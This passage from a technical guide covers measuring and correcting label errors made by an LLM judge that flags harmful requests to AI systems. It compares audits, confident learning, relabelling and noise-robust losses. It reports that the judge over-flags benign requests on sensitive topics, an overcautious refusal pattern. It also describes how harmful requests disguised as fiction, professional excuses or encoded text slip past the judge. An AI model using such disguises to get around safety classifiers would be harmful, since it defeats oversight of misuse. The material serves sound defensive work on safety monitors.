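Reviewers also overlook harm, and rechecking the items they labeled harmful doesn't reveal what they missed. Mohl and colleagues planned their sample on the assumption that people would notice 80% of faults. At that rate, finding no harm in the last stratum would be compatible with about 3,500 misses instead of 2,800.

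The correction formula also requires that, among requests with the same true label, the reviewers' mistakes be unrelated to the judge's. This is doubtful for disguised requests, because a good cover story can fool both. If reviewers overlooked half of the harmful requests that the judge missed but made no other mistakes, β would appear to be 11%. Adding reviewers with the same background wouldn't help much, but specialists in the subject might recognise that a disguised request is harmful.

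### Two reviewers and an unclear policy

With only one label per request, nobody can tell how reliable the reviewers are. Two independent labels at least show where reviewers disagree, and a third person can decide those cases.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a small audit of this kind. Two of the researchers independently sorted 240 model responses into three classes: safe or a refusal, ambiguous or partly compliant, and harmful. They gave the same label to 193 (80%) and settled the other 47 between them. The final labels were 74 safe, 108 ambiguous and 58 harmful.

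That left 132 responses with a clear label for testing the judges. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of them (78%), Llama Guard on 102 (77%) and the HarmBench classifier on 88 (67%). The researchers deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so these figures don't show how often the judges err in normal use. Including those responses probably also raised the share of ambiguous cases.

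How the 108 ambiguous responses are counted matters more than the differences between the judges. The harmful share of the sample is 24% if they are counted as benign and 69% if they are counted as harmful. That range can be narrowed only by deciding how to label partial compliance.

An audit form that offers only "harmful" and "benign" hides this problem. Reviewers who must pick one will guess, and the developer will count half of the guesses as judge errors. It is better to ask reviewers for three things: a label, the policy clause that supports it, and whether the policy settles the case at all. The person who resolves disagreements can then sort them by cause:

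- If one reviewer misread the request or overlooked a clause, the other's label stands.
- If both readings fit the policy, the request has no reference label until the policy's owner makes a ruling. The ruling goes into the policy, and the judge relabels similar requests.
- If the reviewers agree on a label and a clause but the judge's verdict differs, the judge has made an error.

Only errors of the last kind belong in α and β. The developer can compute both rates twice, once counting all the requests that remain unclear as harmful and once counting them all as benign. If the two results differ by more than the width of the confidence intervals, further reviewing isn't worth paying for until someone has clarified the policy.

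## Finding and repairing wrong labels

An audit estimates how many of the judge's labels are wrong, but it identifies only the ones that reviewers read. In the worked example, 3,000 reviews across the three strata find 863 of the 31,700 wrong labels. To find the rest, a developer needs a signal that takes less work to obtain than a human review and differs between right and wrong labels.

### Confident learning

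The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. It needs no reference labels. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on the judge labels and looks for requests whose score contradicts their label:

1. Out-of-fold predictions. The developer splits the data into four parts, trains on three and scores the fourth, and repeats this until every request has a score *p* from a classifier that never saw its label. A classifier can memorise the labels it trains on, including the wrong ones.
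2. Class thresholds. The harmful threshold is the average of *p* among requests labelled harmful, and the benign threshold is the average of 1 − *p* among requests labelled benign. These averages adjust for a classifier that is overconfident about one class.
3. The joint table. A request counts as truly harmful if *p* reaches the harmful threshold, and as truly benign if 1 − *p* reaches the benign one. If it passes both, the higher probability decides. If it passes neither, the method leaves it out. The counts form a table of judge label against apparent true class, and the method scales each row up to the actual number of labels.
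4. Pruning. The developer removes the requests whose label and apparent class differ. A variant takes only the number of errors from the table and removes that many requests, starting with the most contradictory scores.
5. Retraining. The final classifier trains on the remaining data, with each class weighted up to make up for what pruning removed.

Suppose first that the errors in the worked example were random, so that the classifier gives every harmful request a harmful score of 0.80 and every benign one 0.03. The harmful threshold is the average harmful score of the 37,700 requests labelled harmful, which is 0.19. Benign requests have a benign score of 0.97, just above the benign threshold of 0.968.

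| | Apparently harmful | Apparently benign |
|---|---|---|
| Judge label: harmful | 8,000 | 29,700 |
| Judge label: benign | 2,000 | 960,300 |

The table is exactly right, and pruning removes all 31,700 wrong labels. In retraining, each remaining harmful request gets a weight of 10,000/8,000, or 1.25. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error in cases like this, and that it still works when the scores are moderately wrong. The proof assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class.

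### When the classifier has learned the judge's bias

The judge's errors in the worked example depend heavily on the topic, which violates that assumption. The next table shows the results of the same procedure for classifiers that learned different things from the labels. The judge's true precision is 21%.

| What the scores reflect | Labels marked wrong | Actually wrong | Estimated precision of the judge |
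|---|---|---|---|
| True class only (random errors) | 31,700 | 31,700 | 21% |
| All four groups | 3,000 | 3,000 | 73% |
| The kinds of request the judge over-flags | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93% |
| Only whether the topic is sensitive | 66,800 | 3,000 | 91% |

The third row assumes that all 27,000 wrong flags on sensitive topics fall on recognisable kinds of request, such as those containing exploit code. The classifier scores these requests close to 1, which agrees with the judge's labels, so confident learning counts the wrong flags as correct and estimates the judge's precision at 93%.

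A classifier that detects only the topic does even more damage. It scores every sensitive request 0.35, which is above the harmful threshold of 0.32, so the method treats them all as harmful. The method keeps the 27,000 wrong flags and marks 63,000 correct benign labels as errors. Pruning would remove those correctly labeled examples, from which the classifier could learn that a sensitive topic alone doesn't make a request harmful.

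In the second row, the wrong flags are spread evenly over the benign sensitive requests, which score 0.30 and pass neither threshold. A plain cut-off at 0.5 would do much better, finding 30,000 wrong labels. It would also wrongly mark 800 correct labels, those on all the disguised requests that the judge caught.

This problem also appears with real labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate-speech classifiers trained on human labels and on language-model labels. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 0.90, compared with 11% to 30% for labels from a GPT model and 21% to 39% for labels from a Qwen model. A developer who reviews only low-confidence requests would therefore miss more of the errors that come from a language model's labels.

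Detection methods can perform better in tests with artificial errors than they would on real ones. Northcutt and colleagues' method beat seven others on a standard image collection, but they had created the errors by flipping labels at random, at rates that depended only on the class. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that errors that came from human annotators were harder to detect than artificial ones. Their detector ranks items by the loss of a fine-tuned language model that wasn't trained on them, and it outperformed more complex methods.

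*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) compared ten detectors, including confident learning, on 19 text and tabular datasets. It is the closest test to the case of judge errors because some of the labels came from imperfect automatic rules, which err systematically, as a judge does. Removing suspect labels helped less with errors from these rules than with random errors.

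The benefit also depended on how the researchers chose the number of labels to remove. When they chose it using correctly labelled validation data, removal improved the final classifier most of the time. When the validation labels came from the same faulty rules, removal didn't help, and removing nothing often seemed to be the best setting. A developer should therefore tune any automatic clean-up on reference labels.

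### The judge's own confidence

A developer can look for likely errors by reading the probability that the judge assigned to its answer, asking it to state its confidence, or repeating the question and counting how often the answer changes. Hu compared all three methods on the six general-purpose models. Token probability ranked errors best for every model. Stated confidence came second and agreement among five sampled answers came last for five of the models, and the two were about equal for the sixth.

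The models were overconfident, averaging 94% confidence but 74% accuracy. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that shrinks all of a model's scores by the same factor, made the mismatch between confidence and accuracy 2.8 to 6.0 times smaller. But it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence, so it doesn't help to find errors. Confidence scores help with that only if errors are concentrated among the least confident verdicts. The shares below follow from Hu's error rates.

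| Model | Error rate | Errors in the least confident 20% | Errors in the least confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 57% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 42% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 47% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 34% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 28% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 25% | 64% |

Choosing a fifth of the items at random would catch 20% of the errors, so confidence is a useful signal for the best model but nearly useless for the worst. Llama, which over-flags the most, usually assigns high confidence to its wrong flags. On benign items, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 73 percentage points. Reviewing low-confidence labels is reasonable, as long as high confidence isn't taken as evidence that a label is correct.

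Disagreement between prompts has a similar weakness. Gemma wrongly flagged 34% of the benign XSTest prompts under the original instructions and 35% under a paraphrase, so rewording may reveal few of its errors. Swapping the answer letters cut the figure to 14%, so at least 20 of every 34 wrong flags changed. A developer who uses disagreement to find wrong labels should vary more than the phrasing.

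### Neighbours in activation space

An activation probe already needs the monitored model's activations, so the developer can also use them to find similar requests. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) used the hidden representations of BERT, an early language model, to find the training example closest to each test item. If that example's label contradicted BERT's prediction for the test item, the label was suspect. Ranking examples by training loss required checking about 65% of the training data to find as many wrong labels. Training loss is a weak baseline, since a model can memorise its training labels.

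Neighbours with judge labels have the same problem as the classifier, because a wrongly flagged question about exploit code will mostly have other wrongly flagged questions around it. Comparing requests only with neighbours that people have reviewed avoids this. The audit provides 788 flags that reviewers found wrong and 212 they found right, and a flagged request that resembles the wrong ones is worth checking. The developer can also train a small probe on these 1,000 requests to predict which of the other 36,700 flags are wrong.

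Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, developed a more elaborate version of this idea. AURA estimates the probability *q* that a person would agree with each of the judge's verdicts, and it works in rounds:

1. A small network learns to predict agreement from the human-checked items and from the items on which earlier estimates were confident.
2. AURA adjusts each prediction according to similar items and the human-checked examples.
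3. For uncertain items, it moves *q* towards the outcomes of the trusted examples they most resemble, with a limit on the total adjustment.
4. It sends the items with the highest priority to human reviewers. Priority is higher if *q* is near 0.5, if the item would strongly influence the network, if it is unlike anything already reviewed, or if it received a large upward adjustment in step 3.

In the experiments, judges chose the better of two answers, and AURA corrected their choices. On coding questions, GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 63.9% of 2,949 comparisons. AURA raised this to 67.2% with about 101 human checks, while four standard methods made the labels worse even with 590 checks. For a small Qwen model, agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 checks, although separate runs differed by up to 10 points.

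Spreading the corrections to similar items mattered more than choosing which items to check. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA improved agreement by 3.3 points, or by 2.8 points when it chose the items to check at random. Without step 3, agreement fell at least 10 points below the judge's own.

AURA hasn't been tested on harmfulness labels. Its judges were wrong on more than a third of comparisons, whereas the judge in the worked example is wrong on 3% of requests. The flagged requests are closer to AURA's setting, since wrong labels are common among them and similar ones probably cluster. AURA is less promising for misses, because a disguised request may closely resemble thousands of harmless ones.

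A probe can help find misses if it is trained on labels from a source other than the judge, such as the audit or an expert-written dataset. The developer then reviews the unflagged requests that the probe scores highest. OpenAI's related method, LASER, combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable data for safety evaluation.

### Relabelling

If the developer's list of suspect labels is short, the best repair is to have people relabel the requests on it. In the worked example, one such list is the 3,500 flagged requests that look ordinary. Of these, 2,700 are harmless, and the other 800 are the disguised requests that the judge caught. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take 58 hours. The review would correct nearly all the wrong flags on ordinary subjects and confirm 800 examples of the kind of harm that is hardest to detect. The main risk, as in the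 audit, is that reviewers defer to the judge.

Most teams can't review the 34,200 flagged requests on sensitive topics by hand, but a stronger judge with more time to reason can relabel them, along with the 20,000 suspicious unflagged ones. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning on four safety datasets. Reasoning raised its average F1 score from 64.4 to 71.2. The gain was 10.6 points on ToxicChat but only 3.5 on WildGuardMix, which contains many adversarial prompts. The model also had to name the type of harm, so part of the improvement may not apply to a simple harmful-or-benign label.

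More reasoning can also lead a judge to make fewer wrong flags but more misses, as it did for the Llama model that Hu tested. If the developer relabels only flagged requests, every correct flag that the second judge overturns becomes a new miss.

How well relabelling works depends on how many errors the two judges share. Suppose the stronger judge wrongly flags 10% of all benign sensitive requests and makes no other mistakes. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it will confirm 2,700 of the 27,000 wrong flags, and precision on sensitive topics will rise from 21% to 73%. If it errs only where the first judge did, it will confirm 9,000, and precision will rise to 44%.

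Before paying for the whole run, the developer can test how much the two judges' errors overlap by giving the stronger judge the 716 requests on sensitive topics that the audit found were wrongly flagged. The stronger judge would confirm about 72 of those flags if its errors were independent of the first judge's, and about 239 if they all overlapped. It should see the policy and the request, but not the first judge's verdict. Wen and colleagues had models write explanations for labels they had already been given, which is useful for training but a poor way to check a label.

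A model's confident disagreement with a label isn't enough reason to overwrite the label automatically. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to look for mistakes in human labels. When a model was more than 95% confident in a different label, the human label was wrong over two-thirds of the time, but in many of the other cases the model was probably wrong. Automatic repair still improved the classifiers trained on the data by up to 4%. For misuse labels, a sensible compromise is to accept the second judge's verdict on kinds of request where the audit sample shows it is reliable, and have people decide the rest.

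### Dropping and down-weighting

Dropping a suspect label makes sense when the right one is hard to establish and the data contains many similar requests with correct labels. Ordinary benign requests meet the second condition, since the judge labels 897,300 of them correctly.

Methods for detecting wrong labels also tend to select hard cases near the policy boundary. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) looks for examples whose labels a model gives low probability throughout training, and these include ambiguous examples as well as wrong labels. George and colleagues warn that detectors can mistake rare but informative examples for errors. If the developer dropped the 3,500 ordinary-looking flagged requests instead of reviewing them, the only disguised requests left would be the 1,700 labelled benign, and the classifier would learn that disguised requests are harmless.

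Before dropping any examples, the developer should count the suspect labels by topic and disguise, and read a sample from each group. If dropping them would remove a large share of any group, relabelling is safer.

Down-weighting suits groups where the developer knows how many labels are wrong but not which ones. Each label stays in training, with a weight equal to the estimated probability that it is right. About 21% of the flags on sensitive topics are right, so each gets a weight of 0.21. A classifier that detects only the topic would then give sensitive requests a score of 0.10 instead of 0.35, which is much closer to the true harmful share of 0.077.

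Down-weighting flags reduces the weight of correct flags as much as wrong ones. It also fails when the judge flags every request of some kind, because there are no benign labels of that kind to outweigh the flags. The classifier will still score those requests close to 1.

All these repairs change the error rates, so the audit's α and β describe only the original labels. A developer who needs the rates for later training has to estimate them again on a fresh random sample of the repaired data.

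### Adding examples with known labels

Some problems in the data are easier to fix by adding examples than by correcting labels. If the classifier relies on the topic, the developer can add pairs of requests on the same sensitive subject, one benign and one harmful. The contrasts in XSTest and Lin and colleagues' two bank-statement questions are good patterns to follow. The writer decides the purpose of each request in advance, so the pair doesn't need a judge's verdict, but a person should check both requests against the policy.

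In the worked example, a classifier that already detects the topic can reduce its total training loss by about 6,900 if it also learns to tell benign from plainly harmful requests on sensitive topics. Adding 10,000 correctly labelled pairs raises the possible reduction from learning the purpose to about 18,000.

Half of the added requests are harmful, so the pairs slightly raise the share of sensitive requests labelled harmful, from 35% to 38%, and don't make the topic itself look more innocent. Adding extra benign requests would offset this. The pairs also fail if their halves differ in some way other than purpose. For example, if the harmful halves come from real traffic and a language model writes the benign ones, the classifier can separate them by style.

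To create labeled examples of disguised requests, the developer can have a language model take requests that reviewers have confirmed as harmful and rewrite them as fiction, add a professional excuse or encode the text. The rewrites keep the harmful label, so the judge doesn't need to label them. The audit confirmed 287 harmful requests, and ten rewrites of each would give 2,870 examples, more than all the disguised requests in the original data. The starting requests need reference labels because most of the judge's flags are wrong, and rewriting flagged requests without review would mostly produce more wrongly labeled examples.

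Eiras and colleagues found that style changes to responses almost never altered the human label, but this may not hold for changes to requests. A heavier disguise could remove the harm along with the obvious wording, for instance by turning a request for working instructions into one for a vague story. People should check a sample from each type of disguise and discard any type that often loses the harmful purpose.

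The developer also needs to disguise benign requests in the same ways. If every role-play or encoded request in the added data is harmful, the classifier will learn to flag role play and encoding, and it will again flag benign requests.

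## Training losses that allow for label errors

Repair removes only the wrong labels that someone finds, so a large training set will still contain some. A developer can reduce the damage by changing the training loss. Loss correction uses the judge's error rates, estimated in the audit, to cancel the errors' effect on the loss on average. Robust losses don't need these rates. They limit how much a label can affect training when it conflicts with what the classifier has learned from similar requests.

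Both approaches have proofs, but the simplest proofs assume class-conditional noise, as the proof for confident learning does. The judge in the worked example has feature-dependent noise, because its error rates depend on topic and disguise as well as the true class.

### Backward correction

Write *s* for the classifier's score, ℓ(*s*, 1) for the loss if the label is harmful and ℓ(*s*, 0) for the loss if it is benign. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the ordinary loss with a combination of the two. When the judge labels a request harmful, the corrected loss is

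ℓ̃(*s*, 1) = [(1 − α) ℓ(*s*, 1) − β ℓ(*s*, 0)] / (1 − α − β)

and when the judge labels it benign,

ℓ̃(*s*, 0) = [(1 − β) ℓ(*s*, 0) − α ℓ(*s*, 1)] / (1 − α − β)

To see why this works, take a request that is truly harmful. The judge flags it with probability 1 − β and misses it with probability β, so the expected corrected loss is

(1 − β) ℓ̃(*s*, 1) + β ℓ̃(*s*, 0)
= {[(1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ] ℓ(*s*, 1) + [β(1 − β) − β(1 − β)] ℓ(*s*, 0)} / (1 − α − β)

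The second bracket is zero. The first equals 1 − α − β, which cancels the denominator and leaves ℓ(*s*, 1), the loss on the correct label. For a benign request, the same steps with α and β swapped leave ℓ(*s*, 0). This holds for every score and every ℓ, provided α + β is less than 1.

With cross-entropy, the correction amounts to replacing the labels 1 and 0 with two other numbers:

target for a flag = (1 − α) / (1 − α − β)
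target for no flag = −α / (1 − α − β)

With the worked example's overall rates (α = 3%, β = 20%), these targets are 1.26 and −0.04. A flag counts for more than one harmful request because it also accounts for the harmful requests the judge missed. Each unflagged request counts for slightly less than zero to offset the wrong flags. Over the whole dataset, the targets add up to 10,000, the true number of harmful requests.

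Suppose the classifier scores a harmful request 0.90. With the correct label, the loss would be 0.105. The corrected loss is −0.465 if the judge flagged the request and 2.388 if the judge missed it. The average of these two values, weighted 80 to 20, is again 0.105.

The negative value is a weakness because the corrected loss of a flagged request falls without limit as its score approaches 1. A classifier that can memorise individual labels can therefore keep lowering the total loss without learning anything useful. A linear probe is less able to do this. Natarajan and colleagues also show that the corrected cross-entropy is still convex for a linear classifier, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

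### Forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, gave backward correction its name and tested it against an alternative, forward correction, which leaves the labels alone and changes the predictions. If a request is harmful with probability *s*, the judge will flag it with probability

*f* = α + (1 − α − β) *s*

Forward correction compares *f*, instead of *s*, with the judge label *y*:

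loss = −*y* ln *f* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *f*)

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency. Training therefore moves *f* towards the share of similar requests that the judge flags, and *s* towards the share that are harmful. In the worked example, *f* can only range from 0.03 to 0.80, so even when *s* is 1, there is a 20% chance that the judge misses the harmful request.

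This guarantee is weaker than the one for backward correction. Both losses are minimized by the same classifier as training on correct labels, but only the backward loss has the same expected value for every classifier. However, the forward loss is never negative, and it reduces the effect of labels that the classifier scores as unlikely. For the harmless firewall question that the judge flagged and the classifier scored 0.02, forward correction lowers the loss from 3.9 to 3.1 and reduces the gradient with respect to the score to about a third of its uncorrected size.

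Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction usually did better than backward correction in practice. They suspect the reason is numerical, since both methods are optimal with unlimited data.

Neither method prevents memorisation. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that a network able to memorise its training set gains nothing from forward correction, because the best fit to each individual label is still a score of 1 for every flagged example and 0 for every other. A small probe is less prone to this than a fine-tuned language model.

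*Label Noise* (2023) proposes that training should not push the loss below a floor, which is the lowest loss a classifier can reach without memorising when some labels are wrong. In the worked example, the floor is 0.076 for a classifier that can tell all four groups apart. A developer who computed the floor from the overall error rates would get 0.138, but even a classifier that detects only the topic can get a lower loss than that. The floor is therefore useful only if the error rates are accurate for each kind of request.

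### What the overall rates do to the worked example

Suppose the classifier detects only whether a topic is sensitive. It can then learn one score for the 97,500 requests on sensitive topics and one for the 902,500 that look ordinary. Forward and backward correction both aim at the same value for each:

corrected harmful share = (share flagged − α) / (1 − α − β)

The judge flags 35.1% of the sensitive requests and 0.39% of the ordinary-looking ones. With the overall rates, the formula gives

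sensitive: (0.351 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 41.7%
ordinary-looking: (0.0039 − 0.03) / 0.77 = −3.4%

The true shares are 7.7% and 0.28%. Without correction, the classifier would have scored sensitive requests 0.35, so the correction worsened its bias against sensitive topics. The correction allows for wrong flags on 3% of benign requests, but the judge flags 30% of benign sensitive requests, and the correction treats the other flags as real harm. It then scales the result up to compensate for a 20% miss rate, although the judge misses only 4% of plain harmful requests.

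The negative share of harmful requests among ordinary-looking ones is impossible, so backward correction pushes their scores ever closer to 0, and forward correction settles at exactly 0. The estimated counts of harmful requests, about 40,600 on sensitive topics and −30,600 elsewhere, still add up to the correct total of 10,000, so a developer who checked only the total would find nothing wrong.

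Before training, a developer can check the error rates by applying the formula to each topic, language and type of framing. If the estimated share is below 0% or above 100% by more than chance would explain, the error rates are wrong for that group. This check misses many errors, because a wrong share such as 41.7% can look plausible.

### Correcting each group separately

The proof of backward correction still works if α and β vary between requests, as long as each request's loss is corrected with that request's own rates. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives this general version and shows that it reduces to the formula of Natarajan and colleagues when the rates depend only on the true class. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) also states loss correction with item-specific rates. Nobody knows the judge's error rate on a single request,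 but an audit can estimate the rate for a group of requests.

The developer therefore uses the rates for each request's topic in the loss. With the true rates of the worked example, the corrected shares come out right:

| | Sensitive topic | Ordinary-looking |
|---|---|---|
| α, β | 30%, 4% | 0.3%, 68% |
| Share flagged | 35.1% | 0.39% |
| Corrected with overall rates | 41.7% | −3.4% |
| Corrected with group rates | 7.7% | 0.28% |
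| True harmful share | 7.7% | 0.28% |
| Target for a flag | 1.06 | 3.15 |
| Target for no flag | −0.45 | −0.01 |

On sensitive topics, an unflagged request gets a target of −0.45, which means the missing flag is treated as strong evidence that the request is harmless. On ordinary-looking requests, the judge misses about two disguised harmful requests for each one it catches, so each flag counts as more than three harmful requests.

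With a single pair of error rates, the corrected score always rises with the uncorrected one, so a classifier with plenty of data would rank requests in the same order with or without the correction. The developer could get the same decisions by moving the threshold. Using separate rates for each group can change the order. A classifier that can recognise all four groups would ordinarily score disguised requests 0.32 and benign sensitive ones 0.30. After correction by group, it would score them 1 and 0.

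The improvement depends on estimates that are hard to get right when harm is rare. The audit put α for ordinary benign requests between 0.23% and 0.37%. At the lower limit, the corrected share implies about 4,500 disguised requests in the dataset, and at the upper limit about 500. The true number is 2,500. For sensitive topics, the harmful share varies much less proportionally, from 9.1% at the audit's lower limit for α (29%) to 6.3% at its upper limit (31%).

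Natarajan and colleagues found their method fairly tolerant of inaccurate label-error rates, even ones that were off by 10 to 40 percentage points. But the smaller class made up at least 29% of each of the six datasets. When harm is rare, a tiny error in α can have more effect than all the real harm in a group.

Correction also increases the effect of chance. In the error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove, the main term is proportional to

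(1 + |α − β|) / (1 − α − β)

and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The factor is 1 for perfect labels, 1.9 for sensitive topics and 5.3 for ordinary-looking requests. By that measure, learning from the corrected labels on ordinary-looking requests could take 28 times as many examples as learning from correct ones. A bound describes a bad case, so the real cost may be lower.

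For unstable corrections, Patrini and colleagues suggest a compromise that, in the two-class case, shrinks both error rates by the same factor. Halving them for ordinary-looking requests reduces the target for a flag from 3.15 to 1.52. This makes the correction much less noisy but adds a modest bias, so the harmful share is 0.36% instead of 0.28%.

Class weights change the error rates that the correction relies on. When training the Iris probe, Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and benign chunks equal total weight, a common way to handle rare harm. In the worked example, giving flagged and unflagged requests equal total weight would make each flagged request count 25.5 times as much as each unflagged one. This would raise α from 3% to 44% and lower β from 20% to 1%. The developer therefore has to recompute both rates after weighting, because a correction that used the original rates would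 be badly wrong.

### Errors that no known group captures

Correction by topic assumes that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly within each topic and true class. Suppose that all 27,000 wrong flags on sensitive topics fall on one kind of request, such as defenders asking about exploit code, and that the judge flags every request of that kind. A classifier that can recognise these requests will learn that 100% of them are flagged. With the group's α of 30%, the formula then gives a harmful share above 100%, and the classifier scores these harmless requests close to 1, much as it would without correction.

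If an audit finds the pattern, the developer could treat exploit code as a separate group. But that group's α would be 100% and its β about 4%, so 1 − α − β would be slightly negative. The judge flags harmless exploit code at least as often as harmful exploit code, so its labels don't distinguish the two. No loss can recover information missing from the labels, so the developer would have to relabel those requests.

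Disguised requests can't be sorted into their own group in advance, because recognising the disguise is the classifier's job. The table above instead groups requests by their apparent topic and applies a β of 68% to all harmful requests in the ordinary-looking group. This works as long as the judge misses every kind of disguised harm about equally often. If it catches half of the role-play requests and none of the encoded ones, the average β will overcorrect for the role-play requests, and no target will help with the encoded ones, because they have no flags to scale up.

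It is sensible to start by grouping requests by visible features that strongly affect the judge's error rates, such as topic, language and framing. Splitting further makes each group more uniform but leaves fewer reviews for estimating its error rates. If the audit finds only a handful of errors in a group, having people label its flagged requests is probably a better use of effort than applying a correction.

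### Robust losses

A robust loss treats every request in the same way and needs no error rates. The theory starts from a symmetry condition. A two-class loss is symmetric if the losses for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant *C*:

ℓ(*s*, 1) + ℓ(*s*, 0) = *C* for every score *s*

Suppose that each label is wrong with probability η, whatever the true class. If *L* is the loss on the correct label, the loss on the opposite label is *C* − *L*, so the expected loss is

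(1 − η) *L* + η(*C* − *L*) = η*C* + (1 − 2η) *L*

The first term is constant. As long as η is below one half, the second is *L* scaled down by a positive factor, so the best classifier on the labels with errors is also the best on the correct labels. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proves this for any number of classes.

Mean absolute error is symmetric. With two classes, its loss is 1 − *s* for a harmful label and *s* for a benign one, which always add up to 1. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, because its loss for a confident wrong answer has no upper limit.

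Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry extend the proof to errors that vary from item to item. The chance of a wrong label must stay below one half for every item, and some classifier must reach zero loss on the correct labels. The extended proof covers part of the judge's feature-dependent noise, including the 30% of benign sensitive requests that the judge wrongly flags. It doesn't cover the disguised requests, where 68% of the labels are wrong, or any kind of request that the judge nearly always flags.

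The reason is easy to see from the loss itself. If the judge flags a share *r* of some recognisable kind of request, their average mean absolute error is

*r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)*s* = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*s*

This is lowest at *s* = 0 when *r* is below one half and at *s* = 1 when *r* is above it. In effect, mean absolute error takes a majority vote of the judge's labels on similar requests. That is right for scattered errors, but the judge labels most disguised requests benign, so the majority overrides its correct labels on the 800 it caught. A classifier that can detect only the topic does even worse. It scores every request 0, because the judge's labels are mostly benign on both sensitive and ordinary-looking requests.

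Mean absolute error is also hard to train with. Zhang and Sabuncu trained with it on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using correct labels. Its best accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data was 38.3%, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven passes.

They propose generalized cross-entropy as a compromise. Write *p* for the probability that the classifier gives to the judge's label, which is *s* for a flag and 1 − *s* otherwise. The loss is

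(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*, with *q* between 0 and 1

As *q* approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy, and at *q* = 1 it becomes mean absolute error. Its gradient with respect to the classifier's parameters θ is

−*p*^(*q* − 1) ∂*p*/∂θ

The derivative of the loss with respect to *p* is −*p*^(−1) for cross-entropy and −*p*^(*q* − 1) for generalized cross-entropy, so generalized cross-entropy multiplies each label's cross-entropy gradient by *p*^*q*. Labels that agree with the classifier keep nearly their full weight, while those that contradict it lose most of theirs. At *q* = 0.7, the wrong flag on the firewall question, where *p* is 0.02, has about 6% of the weight it would have under cross-entropy.

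The same rule also reduces the influence of correct labels that disagree with the classifier's prediction. If the classifier can't yet distinguish disguised requests from ordinary ones, it gives both a score of about 0.004. A correct flag on a disguised request then has 2% of its usual influence on training, less than the wrong flag on the firewall question.

The next table shows the score each loss produces if the classifier has enough data and can tell the four groups apart. Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1.

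| Group | Cross-entropy | Correction, overall rates | Correction, group rates | Generalized cross-entropy (*q* = 0.7) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, ordinary | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign, sensitive topic | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Harmful, plain | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, disguised | 0.32 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.07 | 0 |

Generalized cross-entropy is good at suppressing wrong flags on benign sensitive requests, but it suppresses flags on disguised misuse almost as much. In principle, a very low threshold could still separate disguised misuse from ordinary traffic. The larger problem is that training with this loss does little to teach the classifier the difference.

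With cross-entropy, learning to recognise disguised requests lowers the total training loss by about 3,000, and learning to tell benign from plainly harmful requests on sensitive topics lowers it by about 6,900. With generalized cross-entropy, the two reductions are about 57 and 8,100. A small probe trained with the generalized loss would almost certainly learn to tell benign from plainly harmful requests and treat the disguised ones as outliers.

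Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated version. Once *p* falls to a cut-off, which they set at 0.5, the loss becomes constant and the label stops affecting training. They note that this would discard too many examples early on, before the classifier has learned much. For disguised requests it would be a problem at any stage, because the classifier needs their labels to learn that they are harmful.

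According to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026), mean absolute error is robust because it reduces the influence on training of examples that the classifier gets wrong. The unhinged loss, another symmetric loss, preserves the strong influence of examples that the classifier already gets right, and the paper combines the two approaches. Existing versions of generalized cross-entropy are not convex and tend to underfit complex data. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) offer a convex version that trains faster. Most labels on disguised requests are wrong, and faster training would not change that majority.

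### Soft labels

When a verdict is doubtful, the developer can use a soft label, which is a target between 0 and 1. The soft label can come from the classifier, the judge or the audit.

The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes label refurbishment, which mixes the given label *y* with the classifier's own prediction *s*:

target = λ*y* + (1 − λ)*s*, with λ between 0 and 1

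With λ = 0.8, the flagged firewall question gets a target of 0.80 instead of 1. This reduces the pressure to memorise individual labels, but it does little to correct systematic errors. Suppose the judge flags a share *r* of some kind of request and training treats each target as fixed. The classifier's score *s* for those requests settles where *s* = λ*r* + (1 − λ)*s*, which gives *s* = *r*, the same score as with ordinary labels.

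Running the judge several times on the same request can produce soft labels. If the judge flags the request in one run out of three, the target is 0.33. The classifier then learns from disagreement between runs, which a majority vote would discard. If the judge makes the same mistake in every run, the request still gets an incorrect target of 0 or 1.

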